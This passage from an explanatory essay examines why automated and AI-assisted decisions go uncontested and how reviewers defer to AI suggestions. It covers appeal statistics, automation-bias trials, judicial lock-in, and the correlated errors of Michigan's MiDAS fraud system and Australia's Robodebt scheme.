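In British construction adjudication, by contrast, few losing parties seem to take the dispute further. The King's College London study *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) surveyed 166 people who work on adjudications, many of them quantity surveyors and solicitors. One question was what share of adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration in the past year. Of the 164 who answered, 52 per cent said none, 18 per cent said less than 5 per cent, and 13 per cent didn't know.

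These are shares of respondents, so they don't show that 52 per cent of disputes ended with the adjudicator. About half of the respondents had worked on one to five adjudications that year. If one of five disputes goes to court, the share is already 20 per cent, so these respondents could answer "less than 5 per cent" only if none of their disputes went to court. The survey also closed in July 2024, three months after the period it covered, so some disputes may have gone to court later.

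The survey also misses a common way to correct a payment. The respondents most often named "smash-and-grab" claims as a frequent type of dispute, in which a contractor claims the full sum it asked for because the payer didn't send a valid notice disputing it in time. The payer must pay that sum first but can then start a second adjudication about what the work was worth. If the payer wins, it gets money back without going to court or arbitration, and the survey doesn't count this as taking the dispute further.

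The survey suggests that businesses often accept a fast ruling when they have a right to a slower one. It doesn't show how often a court or arbitrator reached a different result from the adjudicator. Human adjudicators made all of the decisions, so the survey gives no direct evidence of how accurate AI is.

### Why people don't contest decisions

For many people, contesting a wrong decision costs more than they expect to gain. A simple rule is that a person will appeal if

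qV > k

where q is the chance of winning as the person sees it, V is what winning would be worth, and k is the cost in money, time and worry.

Suppose a patient values a refused scan at $500 and would pay $100 to avoid the effort of an appeal. Appealing makes sense if the patient thinks the chance of winning is above 20 per cent. A patient who assumes that insurers never reverse a refusal will not appeal, even though insurers reversed their decisions in about four-fifths of the appeals they received in 2024.

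An appeal can be a considerable burden even when it is free. KFF describes appeals as complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors, and a quarter of insured adults in its earlier research had difficulty understanding the terms their insurer used. In construction, the median reported total for an adjudicator's fees was between £12,001 and £14,000.

Some people don't know that they can appeal, or where. Between September 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest, which had reported 169 million decisions in the second half of 2025. The centre has suggested ways for Pinterest to tell its users more clearly that they can appeal. The law firm RPC takes the European Commission's preliminary findings as a sign that platforms must make it easier to report content and to appeal (*Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action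 and transparency under DSA*, 2026).

Delay makes winning an appeal less useful. A patient who can't wait may choose a different treatment. A doctor may also send a new request with better documents, which corrects the denial but doesn't count as an appeal.

Others don't challenge decisions because they fear the consequences. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users in the second half of 2025 for making plainly unfounded complaints, according to Maynard. Platforms need some protection from abuse, but users who don't know what counts as unfounded may not risk complaining. One claims consultant told Nazzini and Godhe that construction firms avoid sending contractual notices for fear of damaging relationships and losing work. The same fear could easily stop a subcontractor from contesting a ruling in favour of its largest customer.

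Finally, some people accept the decision because they think it is right. The challenge rate alone can't separate them from people who gave up.

### Errors in a person's favour

People have no reason to appeal a mistake that helps them. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests for care in full in 2024. If some of that care was unnecessary, neither the patient nor the doctor who ordered it was likely to object.

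Facebook reported a precision of 96 per cent, the share of removed content that broke the rules, and a recall of 52 per cent, the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught. Out of 1,000 posts that break the rules, such a system would remove 520 and miss 480. It would also remove about 22 harmless posts, because the 520 would make up 96 per cent of all removals. Complaints from people whose posts it removed could therefore reveal at most 22 of about 500 errors.

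Third parties sometimes have a reason to report violations that a system has missed. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 posts that users or organisations wanted platforms to take down, and it overturned the platform's decision to leave them up in 63 per cent of cases. Many of these disputes came from groups that monitor hate speech and chose which posts to report, so the 63 per cent doesn't describe posts in general. Agarwal and colleagues use confirmed reports of this kind in the same way as successful appeals, to set a minimum on the number of violations that a system has missed.

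Decisions that are too lenient often go unchallenged, because outsiders are unlikely to notice when an agency pays a claimant too much or a bank's model approves a loan the borrower can't afford. If a developer retrains a system only on successful appeals, each retraining will make it more lenient, because these errors never reach the training data.

### Does silence mean that people are satisfied?

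A low challenge rate may mean that most decisions are acceptable. This is most convincing for construction, where the most common claims in the survey were worth between £125,000 and £500,000 and the parties are businesses that usually know how to reach a court. Nazzini and Godhe see the small number of further cases as evidence that compliance is high. But a business may pay a wrong award because it wants to finish the job, so compliance is weaker evidence that the rulings are correct.

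This reading is less convincing for Medicare Advantage. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 per cent, while insurers kept overturning more than 80 per cent of appeals. If the earlier appeals had covered nearly all of the wrong denials, most of the additional appeals should have failed, but they seem to have succeeded about as often. This suggests that many denials that would have been overturned were never appealed, though the evidence is not conclusive because the kinds of treatment that insurers denied may have changed over those years.

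To test whether patients who don't appeal would have won, an insurer could make appeals easier for some patients, chosen at random. Suppose it sends its usual letter to 10,000 people and receives 1,150 appeals. It sends another 10,000 people a clearer letter with a form already filled in, and receives 2,300. If reviewers reverse 70 per cent of the additional 1,150 decisions, the usual letter left about 800 people without a correction they could have had. If they reverse 5 per cent, most of the people who didn't appeal had little to gain from appealing.

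The experiment can't provide information about people who ignore both letters. To learn about them, the insurer needs to review a random sample of uncontested denials and ask the same patients whether they knew they could appeal and why they didn't. Interviews alone could mislead, because a patient who trusts the insurer may be content with a wrong denial. Comparing each patient's answers with the review of their case would show whether the denial they accepted was correct.

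## Do reviewers correct the first decision or confirm it?

Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about four in five of the denials that patients appealed in 2024, so reviewers do change decisions. But a reversal rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers upheld. Reviewers may uphold an error because they trust the first answer too much, because the first decision has changed the case, or because they lack the time or skill to find the mistake.

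### Deferring to the AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People with this bias accept wrong advice and miss problems that the system didn't flag. Anchoring is the related tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one sees. Most experiments on these biases test AI advice, which people are free to ignore. Reviewers may well be more reluctant to disagree when doing so means overturning a decision already in force and perhaps ordering a refund.

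*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six diagnoses. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

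The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. Of the 560 pairs of judgments, 38 went from right to wrong when the AI was mistaken, and 29 went from wrong to right. The experts' estimates still improved overall, which is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without getting close enough to count as correct. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may reflect the ordinary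 inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice.

Researchers measure anchoring with the "weight of advice":

weight = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk gave it about 0.54. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

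Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is sensible if the reviewer and the adviser are equally accurate and make different mistakes, but it's a poor way to correct the adviser. Suppose 30 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. A pathologist working alone would estimate 34 per cent, the AI estimates 60, and the pathologist settles on 47. More than half of the AI's error remains, even though the pathologist would have been nearly right alone. A hospital that wants the best average estimate may accept this, but an institution that lets AI decide first needs a reviewer who does well on the cases the AI gets wrong.

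Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

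In the earlier example of benefit suspensions, acting first made sense only if the agency corrected at least 57 per cent of its errors. A reviewer who recognised 45.5 per cent of them would miss that threshold even if every claimant appealed. The 45.5 per cent figure comes from a study of mammograms in which the researchers deliberately chose a high error rate, so it may not apply to benefit claims. The comparison only illustrates how much can depend on the reviewer.

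Some reviewers who appear to defer to an AI's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors carry out 260 consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant, which ran on GPT-4o models, produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if they couldn't.

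The AI can therefore account for only about 17 of the 55.8 points, and the study was too small to rule out chance even for those. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis by 12.3 points. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Hidden suggestions would be useful in any study of review, because hard cases mislead both people and software, and a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI will uphold its errors even without deferring to it.

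### Rejecting correct answers

Reviewers don't always go along with a machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four, experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the other studies paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and these workers gain more from finishing quickly than from checking carefully. But the radiologists and pathologists above showed the bias even though they were experts doing familiar work, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent it.

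*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Each person identified a military target in a made-up scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, possibly because they study the uses and limits of AI, though the experiment can't prove this. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

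Rejecting correct advice can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it. The 2024 trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* gave some doctors access to a chatbot and found that they diagnosed hard cases no better than doctors without it. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it failed to benefit from many good answers.

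Wrong reversals matter more as the first tier becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who checks them all corrects 30 of the errors but also reverses 38 (4 per cent) of the 950 correct decisions. After the review, 58 decisions are wrong instead of 50. A reviewer who sees only contested decisions has fewer chances to reverse correct ones, which is one advantage of letting decisions take effect before review.

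How an institution sets up the review also affects how often people disagree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures on carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to enter a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't have to. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

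Many institutions ask for a written justification only when an official departs from the software's recommendation. That makes agreeing easier, as it was in this experiment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking officials to justify agreement as well, which would at least make the effort more equal.

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people demand. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells true cases from false ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before they say yes. If H is the share of true cases they accept, F is the share of false cases they accept, and z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

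d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose an official judges 84 per cent of fraudulent claims and 16 per cent of innocent ones to be fraud, so d′ is about 2 and c is 0. With a recommendation on the screen, the same official judges 93 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 31 per cent of the innocent ones to be fraud. d′ is still about 2, but c has fallen to about −0.5, and nearly twice as many innocent people face an accusation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found a shift of this kind. Compared with a design that helped people weigh hypotheses themselves, recommendations made them more ready to say yes but no better at telling the cases apart. An institution that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss the change.

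### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks laws rely too heavily on reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, but Green argues that the evidence shows they mostly can't. The policies may then do harm, because having a person in the process makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency and its supplier blame that person for the system's mistakes. Green wants agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to show evidence that people can oversee it and to submit that evidence to public review.

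More recent evidence supports Green's doubts about an official who only approves a stream of recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, although its size varies with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. The bias can also shrink. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, accuracy ratings beside each answer raised the doctors' scores by 7.6 points. How well people oversee AI therefore depends on the conditions, and an agency would have to test it for its own task, as Green proposes.

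The objection is weaker for appeals. In nearly all of these experiments, nobody told the reviewer that the AI was wrong. A claimant who appeals can say that the wages belong to someone else and attach the payslips, which gives the official a specific claim to check. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much reviewers defer to the AI in contested cases. They are a better guide to routine approval and to the uncontested decisions that an agency's own staff might sample.

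### Lock-in when judges revisit their own orders

A reviewer who made the first decision has a personal reason to confirm it. In *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, Lynch (2014) applies this idea to judges. The judge who predicts the outcome of a case when ruling on a preliminary injunction often decides the same case later.

Suppose environmental groups ask a judge for an injunction to stop a company from felling a forest. The judge refuses because the groups will probably lose the case, and the company cuts down the trees. A year later, internal emails show that the groups were right. To rule for them now, the judge must accept that the earlier refusal allowed unlawful and permanent damage. Lynch argues that people in this position look for reasons to believe their first decision was correct. They may read new evidence as support for it, and the pressure to justify it grows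 with the harm they can't undo. Lynch therefore predicts that plaintiffs who are refused an injunction will win less often than if they had never asked for one.

Lynch inferred this effect from psychology and economics and did not measure it in courts. According to *Stays of Injunctive Relief* (2016), the idea began with research on investment decisions, and later studies covered hiring, performance appraisals and auctions. Judges write reasons for their decisions and expect other judges to check them, so they may not behave like managers who have wasted a budget.

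Comparing outcomes wouldn't show whether judges are biased toward their first ruling either. Plaintiffs who fail to get an injunction tend to have weaker cases, so they would lose more often even without such a bias. John Leubsdorf, whose rule for injunctions Posner turned into a formula, offered another explanation that doesn't involve bias, which is that the same judge will naturally decide the same case the same way. He thought a detailed early ruling might even help the losing side, who would know which views to rebut at trial. A better test would compare cases that stayed with the first judge to cases reassigned to another judge for unrelated reasons, such as a retirement.

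*The Law of Vibes*, a 2024 law review note, uses some court data to support lock-in. Marouf, Kagan and Gill studied 1,646 immigration appeals and found that in about half of the appeals that people eventually won, the court had earlier refused to delay the deportation. This is good evidence that early rulings are often wrong but poor evidence of lock-in, because in all of those cases the court later ruled for the person it had refused. The study can't show how many other people deserved to win but lost because judges stuck to an early view.

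Lock-in should matter less if different judges hear the appeal, but courts don't always arrange this. In a case about Texas abortion restrictions, a panel of three appeals judges let the restrictions take effect while the appeal continued. Two of the three then sat on the panel that upheld the restrictions. The first panel had written that its findings didn't bind the second, but the second panel often cited them. Lock-in could explain this, or the two judges may have held the same view both times.

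Software has no reputation to protect, but Leubsdorf's explanation fully applies to it. If an agency answers an appeal by running the same model on the same file, it will probably get much the same answer. The officials who bought and approved the system may feel the pressure that Lynch describes, particularly after it has wrongly stopped payments to thousands of people.

### When the first decision changes the case

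Even a reviewer with no stake in the first decision may not be able to reverse its effects. In *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, Lynch (2023) describes a lawsuit over power lines near historic Jamestown, Virginia. The court refused to halt construction, and the company built the towers. The plaintiffs later won, but the court let the towers stay.

An early ruling can also prevent the later review. In *Preliminary Injunctions, Settlement, and Error-Locking*, Kim uses a theoretical model to show that this happens mainly when a court wrongly refuses a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff then tends to settle for less, so no trial corrects the error. When the court wrongly grants an injunction, the case usually continues to a decision that can correct it.

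The best evidence that an interim decision can change the final one comes from criminal courts. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant must wait for trial in jail. The decision isn't supposed to affect the verdict. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used court records from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County to test whether it does.

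Judges tend to detain people who face stronger evidence or more serious charges, so simply comparing the conviction rates of detained and released defendants would be misleading. But some bail judges are stricter than others, and which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty. Dobbie and colleagues used this near-random assignment to compare similar defendants whose release depended on the judge. Release before trial lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because it lowered the chance of a guilty plea by about 11 points. These estimates apply to borderline defendants, whom some judges would release and others would detain.

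An innocent person held in jail before trial might plead guilty to get out sooner. Suppose a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of conviction at trial, which would bring a 90-day sentence, and the prosecutor offers 30 days for a guilty plea. If the defendant is free until trial, going to trial means an average of 0.3 × 90 = 27 days in jail, slightly less than the plea. If the defendant must wait 60 days in jail for the trial, and those days count towards any sentence, going to trial means an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69 days. The plea then saves 39 days, although the evidence is the same.

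A defendant who pleads guilty gives up the right to a trial, so no jury weighs that evidence. Having a different judge and a fair trial available would not help that defendant.

People made the bail decisions in the study, but the effect doesn't depend on who decides, so it should also occur when an AI system imposes similar pressure. A claimant without income may agree to repay money they don't owe if that restarts their benefits sooner. A seller may close a suspended shop before anyone reads the appeal. The effect will usually be smaller than in the study, because few automated decisions are as harsh as jail.

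The first decision can also produce misleading evidence. If an agency wrongly stops a claimant's benefits, the claimant may miss rent payments and fail to answer letters sent to an old address. An official who reads the file later may take both as signs that the claimant is unreliable, even though the agency's mistake caused them.

### Less time and less practice

Reviewers need time to disagree. In the pathology experiment, a time limit didn't make experts accept wrong AI estimates more often, but when they did accept one, their answers were further from the truth. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). AI doesn't always free up time for review. The family doctors who used a diagnostic assistant took 10.7 per cent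 longer over each consultation.

Reviewers can become less careful when the first decisions are more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an AI system gets one decision in 200 wrong and an official reviews 40 a day, the official will see an error about once a week, and quickly agreeing with the system will give the right result in the other 199 cases.

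Managers can't easily tell from the override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change, whether reviewers are confirming decisions they should correct. Suppose 10 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors and never reverse a correct decision. The override rate is then 6 per cent. If it falls to 3 per cent a year later, the AI may have halved its errors while reviewers stayed as careful as before, or the AI may be no better and reviewers may now catch only 30 per cent of its errors.

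Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

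The researchers did not assign the patients at random, so changes in workload or in the kinds of patients may explain part of the fall. The doctors were also doing the whole task, not reviewing an AI's decision, but a reviewer needs the same ability to spot a growth that the software has missed. The skill is hardest to keep where AI handles nearly all cases, because only the reviewers still practise, and they start each case already seeing the AI's answer.

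People who use AI agents seem to change how they review as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

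One plausible explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. But an interruption may only add an instruction, so the figures don't show how many mistakes users caught. The experienced group also excludes people who gave up on the agent, perhaps because it worked poorly for them. And a programmer can often see when code fails, whereas a benefits official may never learn that a suspension was wrong.

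### What makes a review independent

A reviewer who didn't make the first decision has no need to defend it. Assigning a different reviewer is probably worthwhile even though nobody has measured lock-in among judges, since it usually takes little more than the time to read the file again. It doesn't prevent anchoring, because a new official who reads the first decision before the evidence can defer to it as easily as anyone else.

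To limit anchoring, reviewers can make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, and tend to reduce it only when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. Judging first takes longer, so it suits the contested 2 per cent of decisions better than all decisions. In an appeal, the reviewer will know the first decision, but doesn't need to see the AI's score or reasoning at the start.

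Fresh evidence helps most when the first tier worked from a faulty or incomplete file. The evidence should come from outside the original file and must not be a result of the first decision, as the missed rent payments were. Reviewers also need enough time to read it, and reversing a decision should take them no more work than upholding it.

For the suspended benefit claim, an agency could give the appeal to an official who had no part in the suspension. The official would use the claimant's payslips and the employer's reply to decide whether the claimant earned these wages in March. The official would write down an answer before seeing the software's match, then explain any disagreement with it. An official who had only five minutes would probably not read the employer's reply.

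## What happens when one error is repeated in thousands of cases?

A careful official who reads the employer's reply can restore one claimant's benefits. But if a faulty rule in the software caused the suspension, the software will keep suspending other people's benefits until someone changes the rule.

Appeals work better for scattered mistakes than for repeated ones. Suppose 100 caseworkers each decide ten claims a day and get 2 per cent of them wrong. One misreads a date, and another overlooks a payslip. Each mistake has its own cause, so a reviewer who corrects it has fixed the whole problem. When one program decides all 1,000 claims, many of its mistakes may have the same cause. Statisticians call such errors correlated, because a mistake in one case is a sign that mistakes in others are more likely.

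Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, but it makes the number much harder to predict. In a batch of n decisions, each with probability p of being wrong, the standard deviation of the number of errors (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r])

where r is the correlation between any two errors. With 1,000 decisions and a 2 per cent chance of error, the average is 20. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 4.4, so nearly all batches contain between 10 and 30 errors. If r is 1, it is about 140, and a batch contains either no errors or 1,000. An agency that hired enough reviewers for 20 errors could not cope with 1,000.

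Government agencies in Michigan and Australia each repeated one error on a large scale. Their systems applied fixed rules that people had written and did not use models that learn from data. These cases are therefore better evidence of how institutions respond to a repeated error than of how often modern AI makes one.

### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). Until August 2015, MiDAS could decide without staff involvement that someone had claimed benefits fraudulently.

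One fault was that the agency often averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, as if the person had earned the same amount every week. Suppose a welder earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. The average is $500 a week, so the welder seems to have hidden $500 of wages in every week of the claim, even though the employer's figure is correct and the claim is honest.

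Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a data import fault often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed to judge their cases.

People accused of fraud could appeal to a judge, but many did not find out in time. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given them proper notice, so they could not appeal before the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a hostile account from a union federation, adds that the computer sent messages to obscure online accounts, often six months or more late. The auditor also told the agency to explain its accusations better, FOX 17's *New state audit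 highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports.

Judges upheld the finding of fraud in only 8 per cent of appeals. News reports presented this as a 92 per cent error rate, although it covered only the cases that people had contested. Selective appeals can make such a figure misleading, but here it was fairly close. When the agency later reviewed the fraud findings that the software had made alone, it reversed 85 per cent of them. A shared fault also affects people who don't appeal, so a run of successful appeals with the same cause is a strong warning that uncontested decisions may be wrong too.

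The appeals did not stop the software, because each ruling cleared one person and left the calculation in place. The backlog of appeals had begun to grow before MiDAS started and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A lawyer complained that some fraud cases were dismissed only after people had taken time off work and travelled to the hearing.

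The agency stopped automated fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, then began reviewing the old ones and found that 93 per cent of the first batch were wrong. Congressman Sander Levin then called for a review of every case the software had decided (Michigan Public, 2016). The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people and overturned 43,928 of the findings, or almost 70 per cent. It promised $20.8 million in refunds, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Even after the fuller review, Dale (2023), then the agency's director, still used the 93 per cent figure in a letter about the $78 million system that would replace MiDAS.

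Staff had taken part in 22,589 of these decisions, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those. That is about half the reversal rate for decisions the software made alone, though the cases may have differed in other ways. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers the first 14,454 staff-assisted cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency traced 72 per cent of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages. An employee who starts from the same averaged figure as the software can easily make the same mistake, so adding a person does not necessarily make errors independent.

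A refund doesn't compensate someone for the time they spent without the money. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The automated decisions had ended almost seven years earlier. The ruling allowed about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

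### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services made nearly the same mistake over a longer period. From July 2015 it took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits. This method works only for people with steady earnings. According to an article on Austaxpolicy, it is especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

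If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who did not respond or did not provide enough information owed a debt, which the department could collect from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the findings of a royal commission, a formal public inquiry. That was far more than the department running the scheme had assumed, but it went ahead anyway.

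It also had no useful measure of its errors. In early 2017 it announced that about 80 per cent of its initial letters had led to a debt. Critics called this a 20 per cent error rate, but the true rate could have been much higher because the 80 per cent included debts calculated from averaged income.

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

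### Why 431 rulings did not end the scheme

People could ask the department for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. Carney made four more such rulings that year.

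Other members of the tribunal often agreed. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. In those 114 cases, the tribunal had not considered the legal principles that might make the method unlawful. Even if each of the 431 decisions had cleared a different person, the tribunal would have helped only about one in 1,000 of the people affected.

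The department's lawyers found no grounds to appeal Carney's ruling, which suggests they thought it was correct. The department could have responded by examining every averaged debt, but it applied such rulings only to the people who had won them. It kept averaging everyone else's income because not every member of the tribunal had rejected the method.

The tribunal's lower level held hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the higher level would have made them public, so by not appealing, the department also kept the problem from the public. Other claimants could not use Carney's reasoning, and tribunal members could not easily learn that the department had not challenged it.

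The department also had no system for spotting rulings that affected many cases. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted to the inquiry that she had never read Carney's decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Yet the decision appeared in a summary she had sent to the department's chief lawyer.

Settling individual cases can even help an error persist. In February 2019 a woman named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and the department recalculated it five days later. The commission concluded that the department's strategy in the lawsuit was to avoid a judgment on averaging. An agency that corrects the strongest cases before a court decides them may prevent the ruling that would have helped everyone else.

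The royal commission also found that officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit laws, had concealed legal advice from the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The advice, from 2014, was that averaging did not comply with those laws. By 2017 the government expected large savings from the scheme, so it had a financial reason to doubt its critics.

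In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised on whether averaging was lawful. In November, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the responsible minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The commission concluded that "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this kind.

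### What repayment could not repair

The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts. In 2021 it also agreed to pay A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest and legal costs. That is less than A$300 for each person the scheme had taken money from.

The royal commission later uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two victims used the documents to seek a better settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved one worth up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation. The rest covers legal and administrative costs.

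People who repaid an unlawful debt can usually choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin the individually assessed ones in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

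Repairing an error on this scale still depends partly on people coming forward. About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), far fewer than the 433,000 pursued under the scheme. One person objected in court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, because they had not needed to in 2021.

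A refund that arrives years later leaves much of the harm in place. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and was confident that there had been other deaths. The new settlement covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, but the judge said that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering. Others went without food or lost trust in the government.

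The government lost money too. It had budgeted to save A$4.772 billion, but the commission put the net cost at about A$565 million, not counting the 2026 settlement.

### When one reversal leads to a search

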